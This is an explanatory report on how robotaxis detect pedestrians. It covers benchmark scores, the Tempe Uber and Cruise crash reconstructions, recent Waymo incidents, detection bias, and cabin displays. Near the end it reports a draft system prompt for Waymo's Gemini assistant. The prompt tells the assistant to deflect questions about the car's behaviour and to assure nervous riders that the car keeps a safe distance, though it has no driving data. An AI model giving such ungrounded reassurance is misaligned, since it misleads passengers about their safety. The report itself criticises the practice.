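The Waymo Open Dataset is one of the main public tests for detectors. According to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026), the test requires an overlap of 0.5 for pedestrians and covers objects up to 75 metres away. Level 1 includes objects with more than five lidar points that labellers did not mark as hard. Level 2 includes every object with at least one lidar point. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels of driving automation. Li and colleagues compare their detector with older ones on the validation set.

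| Detector | Year | Pedestrian average precision, Level 1 | Pedestrian average precision, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2019 | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| CenterPoint | 2021 | 79.2 | 71.9 |
| SAFDNet | 2024 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| STELLAR | 2026 | 87.5 | 81.4 |

Most of the progress in detecting pedestrians came before 2024. STELLAR has up to 500 million parameters and was trained on 50 million driving examples, yet it improved on the previous best Level 1 score by only 0.7 points for pedestrians, compared with 6.0 points for cyclists.

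The score of 81.4 could understate or overstate how well a robotaxi detects people. It may be too low because a person 70 metres away counts as much as one at 10 metres, even though a car at 50 km/h has about five seconds to detect the distant person before reaching them. A person behind a fence also counts as much as one in the car's path. But the score may be too high because the test excludes anyone who returned no lidar points, including some of the people who are hardest to detect. This exclusion may also make cameras look less useful than they are. Adding cameras to lidar raised the score of a smaller version of STELLAR by only 0.8 points across all classes, but any people detected only by the cameras would not have counted if they had no lidar points.

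The score also treats every frame separately. Two detectors with the same average precision could behave very differently on the road if one occasionally misses people for a tenth of a second and the other misses the same child for two seconds straight. The score also doesn't measure how early the car first detects someone, which determines how hard it has to brake.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct detection. *LiteFusion* (2025) explains that nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to the true position, instead of requiring the predicted and true boxes to overlap, and averages the results over four distance limits. A robotaxi also may not run the model with the record score. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company's largest models are too big to run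 in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

### Driving models with no list of objects

All of this assumes that the software lists objects at some point, which some newer systems don't need to do. In an end-to-end model, a neural network turns sensor data into a steering command or a path, and engineers train the whole network on examples of driving. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that work this way. The network may well react to the child, but the reaction can consist of changes in thousands of internal numbers, none of which stands for "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead".

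Two research models drive without producing object boxes that a cabin screen could draw. Zhang and colleagues use object detection and segmentation only during training, to teach the network which parts of a scene matter, and remove both before the model drives. *World4Drive* (2025) trains a driving model without any human labels for objects.

An "end-to-end" system can still produce a list of objects, though. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who points out that the term describes how engineers train a system without specifying how they build it. Waymo trains its model end to end but has it produce explicit objects along the way. Its engineers can then check whether the model has found everything in a scene, and a separate onboard program can check each planned path before the car follows it.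 A display can also use these objects.

A company whose driving model has no such list can add one by attaching an extra output to the network or running a separate detector for the screen. The passenger would then see boxes or figures like those in any other car, but they may reveal little about the driving. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, argue that extra outputs show what information a network contains but give little insight into what it used to choose a path.

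Researchers looked inside a small end-to-end model. They trained a second network to break its internal activity down into simpler features, then edited the camera images, for example by changing a traffic light, and watched which features responded. Some responded consistently, and when the researchers turned individual features up or down, the planned path or the braking changed in predictable ways. These features are closer to the real cause of a manoeuvre than a box from a separate detector, but they are still far from providing a list of pedestrians. Until they can, a rider in an end-to-end car could see a child outlined on the screen who had no influence on the driving, or feel the car brake for a child the screen never showed.

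## Where sensing confuses people with objects

A self-driving car can make four kinds of error about the people around it. It can miss a person, classify a person as something else, mistake a harmless object for a person or another hazard, or detect a person but misjudge where they are going. Serious crashes tend to combine several of these errors. The two best-documented cases are a death in Arizona in 2018, involving an Uber test car, and a severe injury in San Francisco in 2023, involving a Cruise robotaxi. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, but the cases are still worth studying because investigators published what the software registered, down to fractions of a second.

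### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with the wrong class

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, far from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed her. The car's operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show.

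The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. From then on the software never lost track of her for long, but it kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
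| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

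Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software used only positions recorded under the current class, so each time it reclassified an object, it started again with no history. Without a history, it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. When a class lasted long enough to build a history, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road, even though her recorded positions led straight across it.

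The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the NTSB traced to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. That classification might have helped, because the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

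When the one-second delay ended, the software could brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. A car that brakes steadily over a distance d slows to

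v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

where v₀ is its starting speed and a is the deceleration. At 1.2 seconds the Volvo was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber's maximum deceleration was 7 metres per second squared. Applied instantly, it would have cut the impact speed to about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. By then the software had already wasted the four seconds in which gentle braking would have been enough.

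Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but a company can fix its software to handle a crash it has already studied.

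The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched it off during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how she walked. The braking prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are a best case.

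A tablet in the middle of the dashboard showed the operator the route and the car's progress along it. If it had also shown what the software detected, she would have seen a vehicle, a shapeless object and a bicycle alternately appear in the same place, but never a pedestrian.

### Stopping for a bag

False alarms of the kind Uber feared happen in robotaxis. The rider who told Deng and He about the stand-off between two robotaxis also described a ride when "some kind of bag" appeared in front of the car. He thought the wind had inflated it, which made it look large. The car switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road.

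The bag was real, so this was not strictly a false positive, but the car was wrong to treat it as something worth stopping for. Nobody has published the car's data, so any explanation is a guess, but an inflated bag is hard to assess from sensor data. Lidar doesn't measure weight, so it can't show that the object weighs only a few grams, and a planner designed to be cautious will stop for an obstacle that the software can't identify.

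Sudden braking can also cause crashes. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox recalled the software the following year.

Passengers also notice the braking. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that riders in the United States have experienced sudden stops. But a sudden stop alone doesn't show that the car made a mistake. A 22-year-old woman told Deng and He that her robotaxi in Wuhan kept braking hard because other drivers cut in front of it.

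### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside waited at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. It then pulled away with her underneath and dragged her about six metres.

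Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

The robotaxi detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and it classified her correctly. While she was crossing its lane, it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its prediction model estimated that she would be out of the way in time. She did clear the lane in time, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

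The more serious error came next, in the robotaxi's planning software. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, its predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. But the planning software used those predictions only to check for conflicts with the robotaxi's path. It did not account for the chance that the Nissan would hit her, or for where she would end up if it did.

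The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second, the robotaxi's software had stopped tracking her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 6.5 metres from the point of impact. According to Exponent, a braking command at that moment would have avoided her completely. The software sent one about half a second later, after it had detected that something was occupying the space ahead, but this was too late and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

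Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either, since a person needs more than a second to react. Koopman objects that a human driver's limits are a poor excuse, because companies promote robotaxis for their fast reactions and complete view of the road. His objection seems fair for the last 0.78 seconds. It is less clear how much a car should be able to foresee about a collision between two other road users, although some human drivers would have braked as soon as they saw the Nissan hit her.

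The two analyses agree about what happened after the impact. The robotaxi's body blocked much of its lidar's view of the area where it hit the pedestrian. The software tracked her position inaccurately and so misclassified the crash as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the edge of the road after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software didn't treat that lane as a place to stop, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after coming to rest.

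One of the robotaxi's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Classifying them might not have helped, because Exponent found that the software responded to hitting a pedestrian as it would to hitting any other object that wasn't a vehicle. The error that mattered was misjudging her position. The car stopped only because her body was holding back one of its wheels, and the software registered the slowed wheel as a fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

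Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A passenger would probably have felt it too, but would have needed a quick way to keep the car from moving.

### Robotaxis and pedestrians in 2025 and 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings based on video from the car and a school camera. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front, and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The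 robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Only Waymo has described what the car detected. The company wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It did not give the time of detection, but slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes roughly 0.6 seconds even with hard braking, so the car must have detected her at least that long before the impact.

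Waymo added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) treats this as the company's claim, and the figure depends on what the model assumes about the driver. The model puts the driver in the same situation, which presumably means at the same speed. A driver who had noticed the school, the queue and the other children might have been going more slowly.

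A small difference in speed could have prevented the collision. By the formula used for the Tempe crash, braking equally hard over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. In Santa Monica, with speeds in mph, the reduction was at least 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car braking just as hard from 15 mph at the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

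Five days after the crash, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. If Waymo's account is right, the car didn't miss the girl or misclassify her, and the remaining question is whether its software should have slowed the car before it could detect her.

School buses raise a similar issue, because drivers in the United States must stop for a bus with its stop arm out, whether or not they can see a child. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Chen (2026)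 also reports the inquiry in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The incidents alone don't show whether the cars failed to detect the stop arms or detected them and responded wrongly.

In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and is based on three videos, and the file lists no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

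In San Francisco in May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi started moving again, then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox recalled its software so that its cars would stay stopped in such cases. The incident resembles the start of the Cruise dragging, when a car also moved too soon with a person on the ground close to it.

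News reports often describe a crash as "involving" a robotaxi when a human driver started it. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In Dallas the following month, a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Neither report is evidence that the robotaxi failed to detect anyone, but they do show that a Cruise employee was wrong to dismiss such an event as an "insane hypothetical" in 2023.

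### Glare, darkness, rain and parked cars

Most public evidence about how conditions affect pedestrian detection comes from driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver. The largest current investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the first stage covered 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covered 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents (NHTSA, 2026).

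Tesla's software is supposed to detect when its cameras can no longer see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating a suspected failure to do so, which would be worse than missing a person in fog. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that Tesla introduced this check when it dropped radar and began relying on cameras alone. Tesla has since updated the software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to detect the problem itself and slow down or stop.

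The woman with 67 rides told Deng and He she was afraid that a robotaxi might not recognise things properly if it was too dark. Research on ordinary cars gives her fear some support. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The cars with it had about a third fewer pedestrian crashes in daylight and on lit roads at night, but it made no difference on unlit roads at night. Many of those systems used cameras, sometimes with radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should impair a robotaxi that has it much less.

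Reflective clothing can make it harder for a car to recognise a pedestrian. In a study published in 2025, IIHS researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a road at night, and varied its clothes and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing help human drivers recognise a person, but they did not help the Honda or the Mazda and sometimes made them less likely to slow. This may be because bright strips on a dark background don't look much like the pedestrians in the training images. The Subaru's results show that the problem can be avoided, even without lidar.

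AAA tested four 2019 sedans with a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars, much as the girl in Santa Monica did. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars hit the dummy in 89% of the runs. At the same speed, they hit an adult dummy crossing in plain view in 60% of the runs. These cars are now old, and the test did not separate late detection from weak braking. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because no sensor on the car can detect a child who is completely hidden.

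In 2021 AAA simulated rain by spraying water on the windshields of cars with automatic braking as they approached a stationary car at 35 mph. A third of the runs ended in a collision. AAA didn't test pedestrians in these conditions, but they would probably be harder to detect than a car because they are smaller.

A US rule, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians from September 2029. The tests use dummies in daylight and in the dark, and in one daylight test a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. They don't include reflective clothing, so a car could pass and still have the problem IIHS found. They also don't assess whether a self-driving car slows down near a school before anyone appears.

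### Children and people with darker skin

A detector can also work better for some people than for others. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern of the Georgia Institute of Technology tested image detectors on pedestrians from a public driving dataset. Human labellers had sorted the pedestrians into groups with lighter and darker skin. The detectors performed about five percentage points worse on average for people with darker skin. Time of day and partial obstruction did not account for the gap.

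Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran a broader test of eight pedestrian detectors. The first version of their study, in 2023, reported a detection gap of 7.5 percentage points between people with light and dark skin, and one of about 20 points between adults and children. The later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, confirmed the gap for children. Its summary emphasises age and no longer lists skin tone among the main findings, so the evidence for a general skin-tone gap is weaker than the first version suggested.

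Children are harder to detect partly because they are small. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance and disappears more easily behind a parked car. More pictures of children in the training data might reduce the gap but wouldn't remove the disadvantage of being small. Skin tone is different because it affects only camera images, and clothing hides most of a person's skin.

All these detectors were research models that worked from one camera image at a time. Lidar measures shape and distance, so it should be much less sensitive to skin tone, though a child still returns fewer points than an adult. A robotaxi also has many frames in which to detect someone. The gap in its performance is therefore probably smaller than in these studies, but measuring it would require testing the complete system and breaking down the results by age and skin tone.

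### How often robotaxis injure pedestrians

A list of crashes can't show whether robotaxis are more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers, because it leaves out the miles they drove without hitting anyone. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities.

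The difference is too large to explain away easily, but the comparison has limits. Kusano and most of his co-authors work for Waymo, although they used public crash reports that others can check. The robotaxi figures come from reports that companies must file even for minor collisions, while the figures for human drivers come from police records, which miss many injuries. The researchers adjusted for this, so the result depends partly on their estimate of how many injuries go unreported. They also adjusted for where in each city the cars drove, but not for everything else that affects the risk to pedestrians, such as the weather.

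The crash figures on Waymo's website and the human benchmarks both include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so fault complicates the comparison less than it otherwise would. Waymo's figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

The figures are for injuries because deaths are too rare to compare. Drivers in the United States killed about 7,300 pedestrians in 2023 over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one for every 440 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to kill 0.13 pedestrians over the study's 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would be almost no evidence of a fleet's risk of killing pedestrians.

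The result also applies only to Waymo and the software it ran before February 2025. Tesla's and Zoox's robotaxis have different sensors and much less mileage, so the 92% figure can't be applied to them.

A low injury rate doesn't mean that the software detects people almost perfectly. A car that drives slowly, keeps its distance and is never drunk or distracted by a phone could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, even if it often misclassified them. Most of these errors would injure nobody, so crash statistics would not record them, but a passenger could still notice an unexplained stop or a mistake on the cabin screen.

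## What cabin screens show of the people around the car

Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis show nearby pedestrians on a screen for the passenger. Its newer Ojai vans may show them only some of the time or not at all, and Waymo's public descriptions don't make clear which. Designers have to turn the tracked boxes from the car's software into a picture that a passenger can understand at a glance. This takes several steps, any of which can make the picture differ from what the car has detected.

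### From a detection to a figure

The fullest public account of these steps is an interview with Ryan Powell, then Waymo's head of user-experience design, in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. It dates from a few months after Waymo began its paid service in Arizona, when its cars were white minivans.

A robotaxi detects far more than a passenger could take in, so designers start by leaving things out. Powell said that riders care most about other people, so Waymo drew pedestrians in the most detail and dimmed the buildings. *Here's the First Look Inside Waymo's Self-Driving Minivans* (Korosec, 2017) describes an earlier version of the screen that added trees and buildings only about every five seconds.

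When an object is missing from the screen, a passenger can't tell whether the designers left it out or the car missed it. A figure on the screen is decent evidence that the car has detected someone, but a passenger can infer much less from an empty pavement. A display that draws objects by class also omits anything the software hasn't classified. Such a display would have shown nothing of the woman under the Cruise robotaxi, because the software never classified her legs.

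Designers also have to keep figures from flickering on the screen. If a person's detection score hovers around the threshold for display, their figure may blink on and off several times a second. One remedy is to use two thresholds, such as 0.6 for a figure to appear and 0.4 for it to disappear. With scores of 0.62, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.58 in successive frames, a single threshold of 0.6 would make the figure blink, while the two thresholds would keep it on the screen. The drawback is that the figure may linger after the person has gone.

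Positions jitter too. Software can smooth them by averaging each new measurement with the position already on the screen:

shown now = α × measured now + (1 − α) × shown before

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. A small α gives smoother movement but makes the figure trail behind the real person. For someone moving at a steady speed v, with a time Δt between frames, the distance is

lag = v × Δt × (1 − α) / α

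Suppose a screen updates ten times a second with α set to 0.3, and a child runs into the road at 3 metres per second. The child's figure on the screen trails his real position by 0.7 metres, so it may still be on the kerb when he is in the road. These settings are invented, and Powell did not discuss Waymo's. The driving software can respond before the smoothed picture catches up, so a passenger may feel the car brake before she sees the reason on the screen.

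### Drawing a person

The simplest way to show pedestrians is to draw the same human symbol for everyone the software classifies as a pedestrian. If the software misclassifies someone, as it did in Tempe, the symbol will also be wrong.

Waymo instead drew pedestrians and cyclists from the lidar points reflected off their bodies. Powell said riders liked to see arms and legs moving in real time. The display underlined pedestrians in white and cyclists in blue to show that the car could tell them apart. Wheelchairs and crutches also appeared.

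This method works better when the software misclassifies someone, because a passenger could still recognise a walking person above a cyclist's blue underline. But it can also make the software seem to recognise more than it does. The wheelchair appears on the screen because laser pulses bounced off it, which doesn't show that the software has recognised a wheelchair or predicts that its user will move differently from someone on foot.

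Waymo also tried showing other vehicles as lidar points, but switched to flat blue rectangles. The points come only from the surfaces that face the robotaxi, so the vehicles looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt how well the car perceived its surroundings. Powell's reason for the change was to reassure riders, but the rectangles may also be closer to what the software works with, since a detector outputs a complete box for each vehicle, including the sides that the lidar can't see.

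### Adding the street, the path and a reason

The software then has to place the figures on a drawing of the street. A small error in the car's estimate of its own heading would shift them all. At 30 metres, an error of one degree moves a figure sideways by 30 × tan 1°, or about half a metre, which is enough to put a person on the wrong side of a kerb.

The display's viewpoint can also mislead. Korosec describes how the picture in the 2017 minivans swung to the left when the car prepared to turn right, to signal that it was looking for oncoming traffic. A human driver looks left at that moment, but the minivan's sensors covered all directions the whole time. The movement was only for the passenger's benefit, though it was reasonable because it directed her attention to the traffic that mattered.

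Waymo drew the car's planned path in green and added written messages. In 2017, when a minivan stopped for someone about to cross, the screen showed "yielding to pedestrians" and highlighted the crosswalk. Powell later described messages that gave the exact reason for a stop, or explained that the car was waiting for people to clear a junction before it turned. These messages help a passenger understand why the car has stopped, as well as notice the pedestrian.

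Explaining correctly why the car stopped is harder than drawing a pedestrian correctly on the screen. Software could check whether a pedestrian was the reason by planning the same moment again without her. If the car would then have driven on, she was the reason it stopped. But if two people are crossing, removing either one leaves the car waiting for the other, so the test identifies neither as the reason. A simpler method is to display "yielding to pedestrians" whenever the car is stationary at an occupied crosswalk. That would usually be right, but it would be wrong if the car had stopped because of a fault. With an end-to-end driving model, even a correctly drawn pedestrian may have had no influence on the braking.

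### Waymo's Jaguars

For several years most Waymo passengers have ridden in a converted Jaguar I-Pace. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) rode in one in San Francisco. An animated map on the centre console showed parked vehicles, people on the sidewalk and traffic lights. The reporter still spent the first few rides in "tense silence", wondering what to do if the car ran over someone's cat.

*Waymo is the way to go for transportation in LA*, an article in the student newspaper WHS Hoofprint, describes much the same picture on two screens, one in the front and one in the back. The writer thought the display helped riders understand what the car was reacting to. In its slides, Waymo (2024) invites riders to follow "what the Waymo Driver sees", using the company's name for its driving system. So pedestrians do appear on the Jaguar's screens, but these accounts don't describe them closely enough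 to show whether Waymo still builds the figures from lidar points.

The accounts also don't mention written reasons like those in the minivans. Passengers can get reasons by changing a setting in Waymo's phone app. Waymo's *Accessibility features*, a help page, lists three levels of spoken announcements: full narration, standard and minimal. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a California regulator, gives "why the car is yielding" as an example of what the more detailed audio covers. The in-car screens show the text of anything the car announces, so a passenger who chooses full narration should be able to read the reason as well as hear it. Waymo designed the setting mainly for blind and low-vision riders, and someone who has never opened the accessibility menu may not know it exists.

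### The Ojai redesign

The Ojai is a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, which Waymo fits with its own driving system. Waymo introduced it to the public in May 2026, in *Same Driver, new vehicle*, with three large screens and free rides for selected passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In late July Waymo announced its first major screen redesign in years. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi* (2026) reports that the Ojai gets the new design but the Jaguars do not. The van opened to all riders in the same three cities on 19 August, according to Washenko (2026) in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.

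One of the three screens is in the centre of the van and the others are in front of the passenger seats, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026). The screens no longer all show the same thing. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* gives the example of a passenger riding alone in the right rear seat. The screen nearest her has the full set of controls, while the other two may show a simplified trip status or a music player. If more people get in, the layout changes to suit where they sit.

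The passenger can also turn on Calm Mode, which dims her screen and leaves what Waymo calls "very minimal trip info", for riders who want "a moment of zen". Electrek's *Waymo adds Google’s Gemini AI assistant and new UI to Ojai robotaxi* (2026) describes it as a mode for people who would rather not look at anything.

Waymo's announcement doesn't mention whether the drawing of surrounding cars and pedestrians remains. Li reports in *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls* that "ride information" stays in view beside the larger buttons, but that could mean only the arrival time.

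Waymo's silence about pedestrians is weak evidence that it has removed them from the display, because it evidently doesn't always mention the view of road users when it describes its screens. The January filing covers both vehicles, and its description of the screens lists buttons, the arrival time, the destination and instructions for interrupted trips. It omits the view even for the Jaguar, where passengers have seen it. Waymo's *In-car features*, another help page, also omits it.

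First-hand accounts of the Ojai don't resolve the question. TravelSort's *Waymo Ojai* criticises the seats, the suspension and the sound, and notes the same "Almost There" message as in the Jaguar, but doesn't mention a picture of the road. On 20 August a reporter for the Times of San Diego was in an Ojai when a man abruptly entered a crosswalk and the van stopped quickly. Such a picture is meant for moments like this, but the reporter had seen the man directly and did not mention what was on the screens.

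Calm Mode very probably does not show pedestrians, because doing so would contradict its purpose. A view of pedestrians also seems unlikely on a screen that shows only a music player or a simplified trip status. The most plausible place for it is the screen with full controls. A passenger who had that view in a Jaguar might have to look for it in an Ojai, and might not find it.

### Asking Gemini why the car stopped

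The July update also brought Gemini, Google's AI assistant, into the Ojai. A passenger can press an icon and talk to it to change the temperature, ask about a monument outside, or request that the car pull over. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the assistant as entirely independent of the driving system and inactive until a passenger uses it.

According to Waymo's announcement, Gemini has no access to real-time driving data. If a passenger asks why the car has just braked, any answer would be a guess, because the assistant can't detect whether the car stopped for a child or a plastic bag.

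Before the launch, Waymo had drafted more than 1,200 lines of instructions for its AI assistant, which cover this situation. Jane Manchun Wong found them in the code of Waymo's phone app and published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. If a passenger questions what the car is doing, the assistant must never explain, confirm or deny it. It should decline politely and make a general statement about how Waymo designs its system for safety. If a passenger is nervous because something "seems close", it should acknowledge the feeling and assure the passenger that the car sees all around itself and keeps a safe distance.

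The released version may work differently. For instance, it can take a request to pull over, which the draft assistant couldn't do. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that some features the company was testing might never reach riders.

Refusing to guess is sensible, since a confident but invented reason would be worse than none. The reassurance is harder to defend, because an assistant without driving data would give the nervous passenger the same answer whether the car had passed a cyclist at two metres or at twenty centimetres. She might trust the car more, but she would be no better at judging when it deserves her trust.

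The same draft lists what passengers could do on the screens, including choosing between a route map and "CarView", described as a 3D visualisation of what the car detects. Its exit instructions are to pull the door handle twice, which fits the Jaguar better than the Ojai, which has sliding doors. The entry therefore doesn't show that CarView is in the new van, but it does suggest that Waymo already treated the view of road users as one option among several before the redesign.

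### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

Tesla, Zoox and Baidu all change their screens through software updates, so general descriptions of their cars can lag behind what passengers see.

The display in Tesla's Model Y robotaxis comes from the company's driver-assistance software. The centre screen shows the road, nearby vehicles, the planned path, and pedestrians as plain grey human figures. Passengers in the back must look between the front seats to see it. The figures serve a similar purpose to Waymo's, but they may not show what made the car brake, because Tesla uses an end-to-end driving model. It is unclear whether the car ever gives passengers a written or spoken reason for stopping.

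Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, and its four seats face each other. Each passenger has a small touchscreen for things like temperature, music and the progress of the trip. The screen doesn't seem to regularly show pedestrians or the reasons for individual stops. Two of the seats always face backwards, so passengers in them are the least likely to see what the vehicle is braking for and would gain the most from a picture of the road ahead.

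Baidu's Apollo Go draws surrounding traffic on a screen for back-seat passengers, including pedestrians as simple 3D figures. Its explanations appear to be much less specific. Most of Deng and He's interviewees had used Apollo Go, probably including the one who kept hearing that traffic was "a bit complex". That message implies the car is having difficulty, which could worry a passenger more than a plain statement that someone is crossing.

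### Showing more or showing less

The argument for showing more is that passengers lose a source of information when there is no driver. In a taxi, Powell pointed out, a passenger can ask about the route or notice the driver watching someone in a crosswalk. He told Korosec's audience in 2017 that this communication builds trust. A robotaxi can instead show a drawing of the pedestrian on its screen. Without that drawing, even an attentive passenger can mistake a cautious stop for a fault.

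Newcomers also have reason to want the display because they may wonder what the car can see and how it makes decisions, as Powell remembered doing on his own first ride. Built In's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* describes how Niedermeyer, a car writer, watched cars, stoplights and pedestrians appear on the screen in front of him as his ride began, then put on hip-hop and leaned back.

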